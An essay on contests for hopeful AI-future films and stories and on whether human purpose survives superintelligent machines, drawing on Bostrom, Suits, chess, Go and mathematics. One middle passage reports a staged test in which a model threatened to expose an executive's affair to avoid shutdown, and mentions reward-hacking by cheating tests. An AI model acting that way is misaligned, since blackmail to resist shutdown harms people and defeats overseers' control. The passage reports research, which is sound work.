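- In *Provenance*, people in 2160 inherit their ancestors' memories through craft, and a young ceramicist begins to inherit one that she cannot hold.
- In *Somewhere Past Midnight*, two teenagers meet inside lucid dreams that people can have on demand, and go looking for the boundless world they expected as children.
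- In *Rock Rider*, a space trucker who is hauling an asteroid the size of a town to Earth finds a stowaway with proof that humans were never alone.

The technology in these three premises is a tool or a setting, and none of them mentions a machine that runs society. The conflict comes from a painful memory, a disappointed hope and a stowaway. The trucker's job is the oddest detail, since a society that can move an asteroid that size could presumably let a computer drive. But the story needs a human driver, and Banks sent Gurgeh to another galaxy for much the same reason.

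Tomas Pueyo, who writes essays on technology and history, decided to enter five weeks before the deadline. He explains how he chose his plot in *Uncharted Territories, the TV Series*. He reasons that stories about the future are usually about new technology and that every story needs conflict, so it is easiest to make the technology the problem. He wanted to show technology as good, so he looked for what stands in its way and settled on regulation. His series begins in 2050. Entrepreneurs escape overbearing governments by going to Mars and to Socotra, an island off Yemen, where they build wonderful things until the old powers surround them.

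This gives Pueyo a villain, a siege and characters who are busy all day. But the good society is under attack almost as soon as it exists, so his series would show the founding and defence of a utopia, with less room for ordinary life there. People still do the inventing and building, and their inventions include artificial wombs and desalination plants. He has also replaced one stock villain with another. A viewer who thinks drug regulators save lives may find his future as slanted as Pueyo finds *Black Mirror*.

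These five premises are a blogger's favourites from a tiny fraction of the submissions, so they aren't a representative sample. The rules called for hopeful technology but didn't require entrants to tackle the harder subject of superintelligence. A three-minute trailer also has to grab people quickly, which favours asteroids over everyday life. Still, the backers' model fits the same pattern. Diamandis wants a new *Star Trek*, and on the *Enterprise* the humans and their crewmates give the computer orders.

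### A contest that put the machines in the rules

The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit tired of seeing the Terminator in articles about its work, ran a more demanding contest in 2022. It offered up to $100,000 in prizes for imagined worlds set in 2045, at least five years after the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine that can do roughly any mental task a human can. There could have been no major war or global catastrophe, and the future had to look bright.

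Entrants wrote a timeline from 2022 to 2045, answered questions about their world, and added a piece of art, music or video. They also wrote two short stories, each about a day in somebody's life. Requiring these stories was a good idea because most utopias leave out ordinary days.

*Peace Through Prophecy*, by Jackson Wagner, Diana Gurvich and Holly Oatley, won one of the second prizes. Its people reinvent their political systems with AI as a partner and adviser, and small communities gain more power over their own affairs. Humans spend much of their effort on governing themselves, and their troubles come from political setbacks. It is one of the more attractive worlds designed for a contest, at least for readers who would enjoy taking part in that much self-government.

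*Hall of Mirrors*, by Michael Vassar, Matija Franklin and Bryce Hidysmith, gets round the contest's requirement for general AI more directly. General AI exists in this world, but people keep it from having much practical effect, much as Vinge's zones confined his powerful machines. Narrower AI systems transform medicine, therapy and the media. Most inhabitants can't tell whether a stranger is human. Society has split into bubbles that barely agree on what is true, and inequality persists, although most people's lives have improved.

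Both worlds therefore leave humans with something important to do, in one because people govern and in the other because the strongest machines don't interfere. A good future might well involve such arrangements, but neither world shows people living well when machines do everything better. The rules didn't quite require that, because a machine can match humans without far exceeding them, and five years might not be long enough to change everything.

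The entries also had a literary problem. A timeline with a set of answers is the modern equivalent of the doctor's explanations in *Looking Backward*, and a reader can admire the world it describes without wanting to read on. The contest served its purpose of paying people to think hard about institutions, but it did not produce a novel.

Of the two sponsors, only Google sells AI. The Future of Life Institute published an open letter in 2023 calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. If commercial interest kept superintelligence out of hopeful stories, the institute's contest should have produced bolder stories than Google's. Judging by the few examples here, it doesn't seem to have, which suggests that the writers had the same difficulty whoever was paying.

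### What the sponsors hope to get

Diamandis told Observer that fear of AI is growing and will lead to serious social unrest, and that he hopes to "flood" YouTube with positive visions. One of his sponsors, Cathie Wood, asked the filmmakers to "show us the upside". Her firm, ARK Invest, buys shares in companies with disruptive technology. In its announcement calling for optimistic films, Google mentioned Flow, its own AI filmmaking tool.

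Eline van der Velden, who runs the AI studio Particle6, has a similar purpose without a prize. The studio is making a comedy-drama called *Misaligned*. She said her aim was less a box-office hit than "preparing people for the transition", according to The Blaze's *CEO behind 100% AI movie* (2026).

The Future of Life Institute wanted depictions of a good future so that people would have something to work towards. That is a reasonable aim for a group that spends most of its time on disasters, because knowing only what to avoid doesn't help people choose between the remaining options.

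Anthropic has suggested that these stories may also matter because AI models are trained on them. In 2026 the company claimed that dystopian science fiction had taught its models to behave badly. This could happen because a language model learns to continue text by practising on an enormous quantity of it, including many stories in which somebody tries to switch off an AI and the AI fights back. If a user then tells the model that it is an AI and is about to be switched off, the model may continue the story by resisting too.

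AI models have behaved this way, at least in tests. In 2025 Anthropic published an experiment in which its model Claude Opus 4 managed email for an invented company. The messages showed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. In most runs, the model threatened to expose the affair. Anthropic staged the scenario like the plot of a thriller, so the experiment can't show how often a model would do this in a real office.

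There is better evidence that the text a model is trained on affects its behavior. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice and colleagues trained fairly small language models on different amounts of text about AI. Extra documents about badly behaved AI made the models' choices worse, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the share of bad choices from 45% to 9%. But the study used documents written for the purpose, so it doesn't show that *The Terminator* or any other existing story has made models behave worse.

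It doesn't make novelists responsible either. Anthropic chose the text its models were trained on and how to train them afterwards, and Butler could not have known in 1863 that his writing would be used to train machines. Later training can also teach bad habits without any influence from fiction, for instance when it rewards a model for passing a test by cheating. Most of the AI films Maynard counted weren't dystopian, which raises another doubt, but models learn mainly from text, and nobody has made a comparable count of that.

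Even if Anthropic is right, it needs a different sort of story from utopian fiction. The story must show an AI behaving well when someone threatens to replace it, but the humans can be bored, quarrelsome or miserable. A company can also generate millions of these stories with its own software, and they don't have to be enjoyable to read.

### Paid optimism as advertising

People who distrust these schemes can argue that they are marketing. Companies and investors who will profit from AI are paying for films in which AI turns out well, at a time when many people fear for their jobs. The sponsors also help to choose the winners. According to Kelley and Inteligencia, Google took part in selecting the fifty films, and XPRIZE (2026) named a Google vice president as one of the judges. Mega reports that an executive from Salesforce, another sponsor, also sat on the panel at the final. The $2.5 million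 is an equity investment, so whoever provides it will own a share in the film.

XPRIZE also acknowledged concerns about the contest's judging and the content of some entries, and removed videos that didn't fit its values from its YouTube playlist. It said that a partner managed the review of entries and that XPRIZE had not yet been directly involved in judging.

The usual reply is that most fiction has been paid for by someone with an interest in it. Virgil wrote the *Aeneid*, which flatters the emperor Augustus, under the patronage of one of Augustus's friends. Shakespeare wrote *Macbeth* while King James was his company's patron, and the play is kind to the king's supposed ancestor Banquo. American soap operas are named after the soap manufacturers that sponsored them, and the US Navy lent its jets and carriers to *Top Gun*. Some of these works are much better than others, and the source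 of the money doesn't explain the difference. Studios that finance killer-robot films because they sell also have a financial interest in how they depict the future.

I find no reason in any of this to think that a sponsored film must be a bad one.

A sponsored film can be good and still be poor evidence about the life it shows. Both contests required a hopeful future, so a writer who followed the premise honestly to a sad ending could not have entered the result. Viewers have to judge the life for themselves, which they can't do unless the film shows some of it.

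Synthesized now has $100,000 to develop a screenplay. A feature film runs about two hours, so this one will have to show one of the boy's neighbours finding a way to spend the day.

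## Whether purpose survives when machines do everything better

The machine in *The Gifted* looks after a town. If it were superintelligent, it could mend a resident's fence overnight, sit up with her sick friend and play the cello better than anyone alive. She could still do these things herself, but a viewer might wonder why she would bother.

Ziller asks much the same about his music in *Look to Windward*, and Yudkowsky's case against the Culture depends on a similar worry. Written out as an argument, it needs a step that people usually leave out, which is number 2 here:

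1. A person's life has a purpose only if some of their efforts matter to a result.
2. An effort matters to a result only if the result would have been worse without it.
3. Where there are superintelligent machines, no result would be worse without human effort, because a machine would get it better.
4. So nobody's efforts matter to any result.
5. So nobody's life has a purpose.

Anyone who thinks purpose would survive has to reject one of the first three claims. But even if all three are true, a person could lack a purpose in this sense and still have a happy marriage, good dinners and a sense of humour. Their life would lack one valuable thing, and they might reasonably accept that in exchange for the end of cancer.

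### No need to work and no need to try

The philosopher Nick Bostrom became famous for *Superintelligence* (2014), which is about how advanced AI could go disastrously wrong. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), he supposes that people build superintelligence safely, use it well, and end up in what he calls a "post-instrumental" condition, where nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose.

Bostrom thinks machines that do everything better than humans would create two problems. One is shallow redundancy, in which nobody needs to do paid work. His solution is to teach people to enjoy leisure, including sport, literature, nature, games and conversation, and he gives historical examples of groups who lived this way. Hammerton (2024), in his review of *Deep Utopia*, finds this part of the book especially persuasive, though Bostrom considers the problem fairly superficial.

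Deep redundancy means people don't need to make an effort at anything, even in their free time. A retired teacher isn't paid to go running, but she has a reason to do it, because it keeps her heart healthy. In Bostrom's solved world, tiny robots could condition her body while she slept. She wouldn't need to study Italian either, because a machine could edit the language into her brain. Shopping would be pointless too, since a machine could predict her taste and pick a better coat than she would find in an afternoon.

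The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* reports that Bostrom doubts even parenting would remain a refuge for humans. Ginevra Davis explains in Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive* that if a machine nanny could respond to a child better than any parent, all "D.I.Y. parenting" would do the child some harm.

The exercise example works because a healthy heart is the same however its owner got it. The parenting example is weaker. In most towns, some couple has more patience, money and sense than a particular four-year-old's parents, and by most measures she would do better with that couple. Yet hardly anyone thinks her parents should hand her over, or that they harm her whenever they read her a bedtime story. She loves them, and part of what she wants is for them to be the ones reading. Parents who insisted on treating meningitis at home would be doing something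 terrible, but most of bringing up a child isn't like that.

### Being needed, being the best and being the one who did it

Suppose Nora bakes a cake for her grandson's seventh birthday. She might be needed, if he would have no cake without her, and she might be the best baker available. Even if she is neither, she is the one who baked it.

Nora still bakes cakes for her grandson, although a bakery on her street sells better ones and he doesn't need hers. He would notice if she stopped. A superintelligent machine could bake a better cake than the bakery does, but it wouldn't be a cake his grandmother had made for him.

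Other results depend even more on who achieves them. If Martin lied to his brother, a machine could write a more graceful apology than Martin could, but it can't apologise for him. It also can't keep his promises, forgive his mother or go to a friend's funeral in his place. The claim that a machine would achieve every result better than a person is false as it stands, because some results require a particular person.

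Machines could take over a great deal of work whose value doesn't depend on who does it. Nobody minds who laid the sewers, and a cure for malaria works equally well whoever discovers it. A researcher who has spent thirty years on malaria ought to be delighted if a machine finds the cure, and if she cares about the patients, she would be horrified by any suggestion of making the machine wait. But she has also lost the work that gave her a purpose, and activities that matter because of who does them, such as baking a birthday cake, may not replace it.

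Doing something yourself also tends to matter only when somebody cares who did it. Nora's grandson cares who made the cake, but a lonely man with no family may have nobody who would prefer his cake to the machine's.

### When somebody else would have done it anyway

A surgeon saves a man's life by removing his burst appendix. Another surgeon, equally good, is on call and would have operated if she hadn't. Her effort still seems to matter, even though the man would have lived without it. Most teachers, nurses and bus drivers are just as replaceable, and if purpose required being irreplaceable, hardly anybody would have it now.

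Someone who accepts the redundancy argument can repair it, though, by claiming that an effort matters only if it is part of some human effort that the result depends on. Amara's work meets this condition today. Another surgeon could have replaced her, but the patient would have died if every surgeon had stayed in bed, so she was doing her share of something that people had to do. Her work would not meet the condition in Bostrom's solved world, where machines would save the patient even if every surgeon stayed in bed.

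The argument also too readily assumes that machines would do everything they could do. A father teaching his daughter to swim could carry her across the pool in seconds, but he stands back, so she has to kick to reach the other side. Machines could stand back in the same way, and human effort would then make a difference again. As with the restrained machine that Yudkowsky prefers to the Minds, this is harder to justify in a hospital, where patients could suffer or die without the machine's help.

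Bostrom briefly mentions zones where utopia would not apply and the machines would not step in. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, says the sentences about these zones are the only ones in Bostrom's book that he appreciated without reservation. A climber who fell into a crevasse in such a zone would really die. But Alexander wonders what should happen if she changes her mind and screams for help. If the machines rescue her, the danger was never quite real, but if they don't, the society lets people die for a hobby.

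### Bostrom's five defences

Bostrom thinks people could live well even if their efforts were redundant. The Independent describes his answer as "five rings of defence" against futility: pleasure, rich experience, activities done for their own sake, artificial purpose, and ties to other people's wishes and traditions. Alexander treats them as answers for people with increasingly strict ideas of what would count as cheating.

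Pleasure is the simplest replacement for purpose. Machines could act directly on people's brains, so that someone walking through a wood at sunrise felt the joy of becoming a parent for the first time. In Alexander's account, this is the worst that could happen to people who can't think of anything else to do. Machines could also supply an overwhelming sense of purpose, but feeling that you have a purpose doesn't give you one, just as feeling sure you locked the front door doesn't mean it's locked. Pleasure might be worth having instead of purpose, but it doesn't preserve purpose.

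Rich experience has the advantage of being about something. People with enhanced minds could understand physics deeply or read Shakespeare as well as the best critics, without expecting to contribute anything to either. Bostrom isn't sure the supply of profound truths would last forever, but he thinks quieter pleasures would. He suggests that the 162,330th cup of tea, on a person's 200th birthday, may be as good as one a century earlier. This resembles Fischer's reply to Williams, which also addresses boredom rather than purpose.

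Bostrom argues that appreciating things could give a life meaning. Thaddeus Metz, who argued that Mother Teresa's life would have been meaningful even if it had bored her, holds that a meaningful life must produce something of value. Hammerton reports that Bostrom concedes that people made redundant by machines couldn't meet this standard, but asks why it wouldn't be enough to love and appreciate what is good, which utopia would contain in enormous quantities. People admire a lifelong birdwatcher who never discovered a species. They would admire him less if he had kept watching birds while his neighbour's house burned down, but in utopia machines would handle such emergencies.

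People do autotelic activities for their own sake. Alexander's example is an English gentleman who walks his dog, plays cricket and reads Jane Austen by the fire. He is active, and nobody accuses him of cheating. He has also found a replacement for purpose, because his efforts don't matter beyond the walk and the game and he doesn't need them to.

People have an artificial purpose when they take on a goal, such as climbing Everest, in order to have something to pursue. A climber could fly to the top instead, as the avatar points out to Ziller. But if she rules that out, whether she reaches the summit depends on her own effort. She then has a purpose in the sense the argument requires, even though the summit matters only because she chose it.

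Some people would want their efforts to matter to somebody else, so Bostrom suggests that one person could give another a purpose as a gift. In Alexander's version, one person pledges to be sad unless a second person climbs Everest, and has a machine enforce the sadness if necessary, so that the climb relieves real misery. Alexander finds this gimmicky, and the objection seems fair, since the first person takes on the misery only so that the second can relieve it. He thinks a World Cup would be a more natural version. Fans are really disappointed when their team loses, and they don't feel that way as a favour to the players.

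However, Alexander doubts that sport would survive. If a computer could predict from a weightlifter's genes and training exactly how much she would lift in two years, the final would hold no surprises. If athletes had artificial bodies, the person with the most expensive one would win. These problems seem worse for spectators than for athletes. Even if a woman knows that she will be able to lift 80 kilograms after a year of training, she still has to train for that year to lift it.

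Bostrom's last defence, which he calls sociocultural entanglement, preserves the most purpose. The Independent mentions caring for someone you love and making them a gift by hand. Alexander adds religious duties and a hard-working grandmother who wanted her descendants to remember her. A machine can't remember her for them or fast for them on Yom Kippur. These cases resemble Nora's cake because they only count if a particular person or family does them.

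Alexander worries that extremely intelligent people might work out which religion is true. If none is, the rituals lose their point, and if one is, going to church might feel like doing a tax return. He may be underrating ritual, since plenty of people who don't believe in God still light candles with their families in December. He also admits that few people today transform society or pursue a great mission. Most are getting by, and they could do that in Bostrom's utopia with far less pain.

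Bostrom doesn't try to settle how good these lives would be overall. Hammerton points out that doing so would require a way to weigh intense pleasure against lost meaning, which Bostrom doesn't provide. The book takes the form of a lecture course, and a dean stops the last lecture before Bostrom can reveal the meaning of life. A reviewer quoted on economist Robin Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, complains that after so much build-up Bostrom runs out of time and leaves the question unanswered.

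### Striver builds a house and Seeker does science

Bernard Suits imagined a similar world in *The Grasshopper* (1978), a philosophy book written as a sequel to Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper. In the fable, the ant works all summer while the grasshopper plays, and the grasshopper starves. Suits takes the grasshopper's side and makes him a philosopher who argues, as winter approaches, that the ideal life would consist of playing games.

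Suits defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Hurka and Tasioulas, in *Games and the Good*, illustrate this with golf. Golfers try to get a ball into a hole, a goal that anyone could reach without playing golf. The rules forbid the easiest way, carrying the ball over and dropping it in. Golfers accept those rules because otherwise they couldn't play golf. Suits calls these elements the prelusory goal, the constitutive rules and the lusory attitude ("lusory" comes from the Latin word for a game). All three are necessary. A farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine isn't playing a game, since he would use the machine if he had one.

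In Suits's utopia, computers that read people's thoughts provide houses, yachts and anything else on request. Science is complete, and psychologists have cured whatever kept people from love and admiration. Suits didn't see the end of work as a loss. Yorke (2019), in *Bernard Suits' Utopia of Gameplay*, quotes his view that the only sensible reason to work is "so that we won't have to work".

Two of the inhabitants want to work anyway. John Striver grows restless in idleness, so he takes up carpentry and builds houses. Nobody needs them, since anyone can get a house by thinking of one, but building one takes more skill. William Seeker wants to do scientific research. The computers already hold all the answers, but he doesn't look at them, just as someone doing a crossword doesn't turn to the solutions page. Suits concludes that both men are playing games, because each could have his result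 instantly but chooses a slower way for the sake of the activity. People could keep up any trade or profession in the same way.

Striver fares better than Seeker. He gets everything a carpenter could want except a customer who needs somewhere to live. Seeker can still enjoy working out a truth for himself, but many scientists also want to be the first to know something, and the computers have made that impossible.

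The Grasshopper then has a vision of how his utopia ends. Some of its people come to feel that a life of games is worthless. They persuade themselves that houses built by hand are better than the computers' houses, and that old scientific problems still need solving. They convince others and finally ban the computers. Eventually everyone believes that carpentry and science are necessary work. If someone proved to them that they were still playing games, they would feel that their lives had been nothing.

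The Grasshopper thinks games are the best way to live, yet he expects most people to find life worth living only if they believe they are doing something useful. Mitchell, in *Reconsidering The Grasshopper*, calls the book's conclusion "quixotic". According to Research Outreach's *Envisioning Utopia* (2020), Suits leaves his readers with a choice between delusion and oblivion. The same article describes an alternative from the researcher Deborah Vossen, who draws on the experience of being "in the zone" to argue that Utopians might live meaningful lives. Being in the zone can make a game absorbing, but players may still wonder afterward what the game was for.

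Yorke's thesis includes an earlier, more cheerful example from Suits. A businessman, J. B. Lovegold, realises he has been keeping a weaker competitor in business because he enjoys competing with him. He has been playing a game for over a year without knowing it, and the discovery amuses him. Suits thought people who learned this about themselves would feel either chagrin or delight, depending on their attitude towards games. The despair in the Grasshopper's vision therefore depends on the belief that games are trivial, which could be mistaken.

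Yorke objects to the utopia for a different reason. He argues that we can't imagine a culture in which nobody does anything out of necessity, so we can't know what games its people would play and have no reason to accept that playing them is the ideal life. This may be true of the games people would invent after a thousand years of leisure. But it seems too strong for Striver, since readers can easily picture a morning in a carpenter's workshop.

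### Whether difficulty is worth anything

Thomas Hurka doesn't agree with Suits that games are the highest good, but he thinks playing a good game well is valuable in itself because it is difficult. His first reason comes from the way people talk about achievement. Tying a shoelace isn't an achievement for most people, making a sale is a small one, and starting a successful business is a larger one, mostly because they differ in difficulty.

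Hurka's other reason comes from the experience machine, another of Robert Nozick's thought experiments. The machine stimulates a person's brain so that she thinks she is curing cancer or climbing Everest when she is doing neither. Most people think a life on it would be missing something. Hurka says she lacks a connection to reality. Her beliefs about what she is doing are false, and she never achieves any of her goals.

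He offers a rough way to measure the value of an achievement, which he calls artificial but illustrative. Suppose Striver can finish his house only by completing the walls and the roof, and each of those requires two smaller jobs, making seven goals in all. Every goal is worth one unit, plus one more for each goal that serves as a means to it. The four small jobs are worth one unit each, the walls and the roof three each, and the house seven, for a total of 17. Seven unconnected goals would be worth only 7. By this method, a house that Striver ordered by telepathy would be worth 1.

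A planning application that needed forty signatures might also score very well on Hurka's account, which counts against it. Hurka can answer part of this objection, because he allows that repetitive goals may add little value. He also thinks that choosing an activity for what makes it valuable is a further good. Golfers want golf to be hard, but hardly anyone submits a planning application for the challenge. He admits that some kinds of difficulty puzzle him. People admire the brute strength of weightlifters but not the capacity of champion pie-eaters, and he leaves open whether there is any better reason for this than tradition.

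John Tasioulas, who wrote the other half of *Games and the Good*, thinks the main value of a game is play, with achievement second. *Games and the Good Life* summarises his view as holding that success in a game is valuable because playing it is already valuable. That article criticises both Tasioulas and Hurka for defining play badly, and argues for a view that includes play and achievement. C. Thi Nguyen, another philosopher of games, emphasises the beauty players can find in their own actions, such as an elegant move. The disagreement between Hurka and Tasioulas matters for utopia because Hurka's account favours people who like a challenge. If Tasioulas is right, a hopeless chess player who enjoys every game he loses still gets the main value of chess.

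None of these values depends on anyone needing the result, so they would all survive if machines made human work redundant. But Hurka's account also shows that the value of meeting a real need would be lost. An article about games in the New Statesman (2019) points out that curing a disease is valuable for the cure and, if it was hard to do, admirable for the difficulty, whereas a game offers only the difficulty. Striver can build as well as any medieval carpenter and find it just as demanding, but no family depends on him for shelter. If both values count, the greatest human achievements have been of a kind that his society can't repeat.

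### Becoming a cyborg or joining a chess club

The philosopher John Danaher drew on Suits and Hurka to defend a life of games in a 2016 post for IEET, a think tank concerned with new technology, suggesting that it might be a plausible blueprint for a world without work. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he compares this with a very different plan.

In Danaher's cyborg utopia, people merge with machines, for example through brain implants, so that they can keep up and continue running the world. This directly challenges the claim that machines would do everything better, since the best minds would be partly human. In his virtual utopia, people let machines run the world and devote themselves to games and other activities where little is at stake outside the activity. Danaher's use of "virtual" covers more than computer simulations. It would include a chess club in a church hall, where members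 could form real friendships and be truly gracious in defeat.

Danaher prefers the virtual utopia. He worries that cyborgs would go on competing for position, preserving much of what is bad about work. The technology may also be a long way off, and an implant may not restore anyone's purpose. If it solves an equation for its owner, a machine has still done the solving while she watched. If it instead changes her so thoroughly that she thinks like a Mind, she faces the same choice as the young woman in McMahan's example, whose cure would replace her tastes, friends and projects.

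Davis thinks many people would choose to change anyway. She finds it odd that Bostrom writes mainly about humans when a world with such technology would probably belong to other kinds of beings. This is a fair point about the distant future, but some people would surely decline to change, and a utopia still has to offer them something.

The virtual utopia raises the opposite worry, that its people would be living in something like an experience machine. Alexander imagines a bored Utopian who spends a century as Napoleon, born in Corsica in 1769 with little or no memory of any other life. During that century he wrongly believes that the fate of Europe depends on him. He has chosen the delusion that overtakes people in the Grasshopper's vision. The members of the chess club are in a better position because they know that little depends on the match and play anyway.

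### What people want from work

Not everyone accepts that play can replace work. Agatonović (2025) argues that work has traditionally been a means of self-realisation, and that Bostrom overlooks how closely meaning and value in human life are tied to it. How much this weakens Bostrom's position depends on what counts as work. If work is any demanding activity with standards of success, Striver does plenty of it. If work must also meet somebody's need, then Agatonović's claim is close to the first step of the redundancy argument, and he would have to show that a demanding hobby can't serve the same purpose.

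*Six Gutenberg Revolutions in a Row* (Liu, Palmer and Erkers, 2026) is an interview in which two novelists discuss what good futures might look like and what has gone wrong with work. Beatrice Erkers, who runs a programme to promote hopeful visions of the future, was surprised by how much they wanted to talk about work. Ken Liu, the author of the *Dandelion Dynasty* fantasy novels, says that customer service workers were respected professionals forty years ago, but that companies then reduced the job to following a script, which made it easy to replace the person with a language model. He thinks the anger at Silicon Valley expresses a much deeper loss of "meaning, dignity, and participation". He has also argued, in ChinaTalk's *Ken Liu on AI, Daoism, and Freedom*, that the deeper danger of AI lies in systems that train humans to behave like machines.

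The person reading from the script was needed, since without her nobody would have answered the phone, and she may even have been the best in the building at it. That didn't make the job a good one, because she couldn't use her own judgement. So when people say they miss being needed, some may mainly miss making decisions and having colleagues who respect them. A machine-managed society could let people make decisions, as Striver does when he chooses where the windows go, and have their colleagues' respect, without making anyone indispensable.

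Liu's example suggests that people's unhappiness in dull or disappearing jobs is poor evidence of how they would feel in Striver's workshop. It doesn't refute the claim that a purposeful life needs efforts that matter, since a good job may require both judgement and a customer.

Citizens might also find purpose in governing themselves, which Alexander thinks Bostrom barely considers. For example, someone has to decide whether climbers may enter a zone where no rescue will come. A machine might decide more wisely, but for many people the point of politics is that citizens make such decisions themselves. However, the machine might not let them overrule it.

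Ada Palmer, who joined Liu in the interview, thinks novels so seldom show this kind of life because it is hard to write about. Stories about empires are easy to write, she says, because a few characters hold all the power. She finds it much harder to write about a republic with 52 interlocking political offices and officials from slightly middle-class backgrounds, and gives the European Union as another difficult subject for fiction.

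Alexander's biggest complaint about *Deep Utopia* is that none of its several short stories is set in the utopia, though he isn't sure he could write one that is. In a part of the interview quoted in Raven's *all iterations of the same one fundamental technological change*, Palmer explains what such a story could add. Her example is choosing officials by lottery, which always works perfectly in the abstract. A novelist can show it "working, being corrupted, working for these people and not those". Suits needed only a sentence or two to give Striver a house to build, but a novelist would also have to follow the man next door, who is no good with his hands and whose grandson prefers the cake from the bakery.

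## What people do when a machine outplays them or work becomes optional

Nobody has lived in Suits's utopia, but many people live with a small part of it. Machines overtook the best chess players about thirty years ago and the best Go players in 2016. In 2026, machines began solving research problems in mathematics faster than mathematicians could read the solutions. Retired people and some lottery winners no longer have to earn a living, which is the milder form of redundancy. If a life without necessary effort lacks something, some of these people should have noticed.

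### Chess after Deep Blue

Deep Blue, a purpose-built supercomputer, beat Kasparov at chess in 1997. A free program on a phone would now beat any human champion, but people still play chess in large numbers. Chess.com, the largest chess website, had one million registered members in 2010 and 200 million in 2025, according to its *Chess Stats*. It announced that it had reached 250 million in *Chess.com Reaches 250 Million Members* (2026). On 17 February 2026 alone, its users played 23,035,551 games against other humans, according to *State of Chess* (2026).

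These are the company's own figures, and an account isn't the same as a player. Only about 9.7 million people used the site on an average day in early 2026. The site opened ten years after Kasparov's defeat in 1997, so its records can't show whether anyone gave up chess then. Smartphones, lockdowns and the Netflix version of *The Queen's Gambit* probably did more for its growth than strong computers did. The figures show that millions of people will take up something a machine does far better, but not that superhuman machines are good for a game.

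Many chess players choose to play against computers. Chess.com's users played just over a billion games in February 2023, about 480 million of them against the computer, according to *Chess Boom Hits New Heights With 1 Billion Games Played In February* (2023). Players can turn down the program's strength, as most would need to do to have a chance of winning.

Audiences still prefer to watch humans compete. Chess joined the Esports World Cup in 2025, and Magnus Carlsen won the first prize of $250,000. Anyone can watch two programs play much better chess for free, but few people do. Carlsen, born in 1990, has been weaker than the software he trains with for nearly his whole career. He gave up the world championship in 2023 because title matches no longer motivated him, but he didn't blame machines and kept playing in other events.

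But nobody depends on a chess player's moves the way patients depend on a doctor or customers on a business. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov, chess players lost only the claim to be the best, which very few of them had ever had.

### Lee Sedol and the players who stayed

In March 2016, Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players of his generation, lost 4–1 to AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind. He retired in November 2019, at 36. He told the South Korean news agency Yonhap that even if he became number one, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". In 2024 he told The New York Times that losing to AI meant, in a sense, that his entire world was collapsing, and that he could no longer enjoy the game.

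Lee also had a long-running dispute with South Korea's professional Go association, and he was past his peak. Still, there is little reason to doubt his account of his feelings, which hadn't changed much in five years.

Other professionals kept playing, and their play improved. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate how good each move was, and checked whether anyone had played the same sequence before. The quality of play had barely changed for decades, but it rose soon after AlphaGo appeared. Players also tried new moves more often, and those moves tended to be better than before.

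Some of this novelty may be imitation, since a professional who copies an opening from a program can be the first human to play it. More importantly, the study measured only the moves people played, not their reasons for playing. A player can get better at Go while enjoying it less, so these results are compatible with Lee's story.

Go programs also turned out to have a weakness. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a leading program. He used a strategy that another computer program had discovered and that would hardly trouble a good human player.

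Lee and Carlsen may differ mainly in when they were born. Lee reached the top of his game when only humans could play it well and then lost that position, whereas Carlsen grew up with strong programs. If so, some of the distress comes from the transition, and people born into a machine-managed society would escape that part. Two famous players are very weak evidence for this, but the distinction may matter for mathematics, where the transition is still going on.

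### Mathematicians before October 2026

Mathematics is a harder test than a board game because research mathematicians are supposed to discover things nobody knows. Early in 2026, a high school student asked the Fields Medalist Martin Hairer whether mathematics would lose some of its magic if machines became much better at solving problems. Hairer thought the field was quite "safe", according to The Indian Express' *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026). He hadn't seen a plausible example of a language model producing a genuinely new idea.

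By the summer, AI models were settling mathematical questions that had been open for decades. For *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, a reporter at Understanding AI interviewed more than twenty mathematicians at their international congress in July and was surprised that many were optimistic about their own work. Yu Deng, who had just won a Fields Medal, predicted that people would supply the theories and AI the technical details. He said people would study mathematics differently but still get the same joy from it. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student, used to face 500-page textbooks without knowing whether they would help. He now asks an AI which results he needs and says he feels more motivated when he reads them.

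Both men were describing a machine that helps with their projects. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the new medallists, thought AI wouldn't remain a helper for long, because it would soon be much better at everything professional mathematicians do. He feels a kind of grief as the old problems are solved, and much of his identity is still tied to being a mathematician, according to Qubit's *Elnyerte a matematika Nobel-díját, aztán bejelentette, hogy az OpenAI-hoz igazol* (2026). He has joined OpenAI to work on safety, a problem he thinks people urgently need to solve.

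On 8 September, OpenAI announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven with a million-dollar prize. Three days later, 25 Fields medallists, including Deng, signed a letter that called the goals of AI companies and those of mathematicians "severely misaligned", as The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* reports. The letter is consistent with what Deng had said about joy, but much less optimistic about the conditions in which people could feel it.

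### The night of the 722 papers

In early October, OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model, with full or partial solutions to hundreds of open problems. It has since retracted some because of mistakes, according to Nautilus' *From Solving to “Digesting”*. Mint's *Is a proof enough if it isn't beautiful?* reports that Hugo Duminil-Copin, a French Fields medallist, found 16 problems from his own area in the papers. The next day he told French radio that OpenAI had "annihilated" his field and that his crying had woken his daughter, according to Revue21's *Maths et IA*.

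More than a hundred mathematicians wrote about their reactions for a blog called Proofs and Prompts, and Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) describes several of their accounts. Matt Zaremsky had spent four years on one conjecture with his group. He compared the experience to slowly uncovering a dinosaur skeleton, only for a rich company to dynamite the site, hand over the bones and drive off. Alain Valette felt that the questions behind 46 years of his career had been wiped away. Tristan Humbert, who was applying for jobs, spent the morning rewriting a research plan that had become obsolete overnight.

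Some of this distress is about careers. Humbert needed a job, and an accountant whose profession vanished overnight might be just as upset. That distress would go away in a society where nobody depends on a salary. People were also angry that OpenAI had acted without consulting anybody, and a machine that consulted people first could avoid that too.

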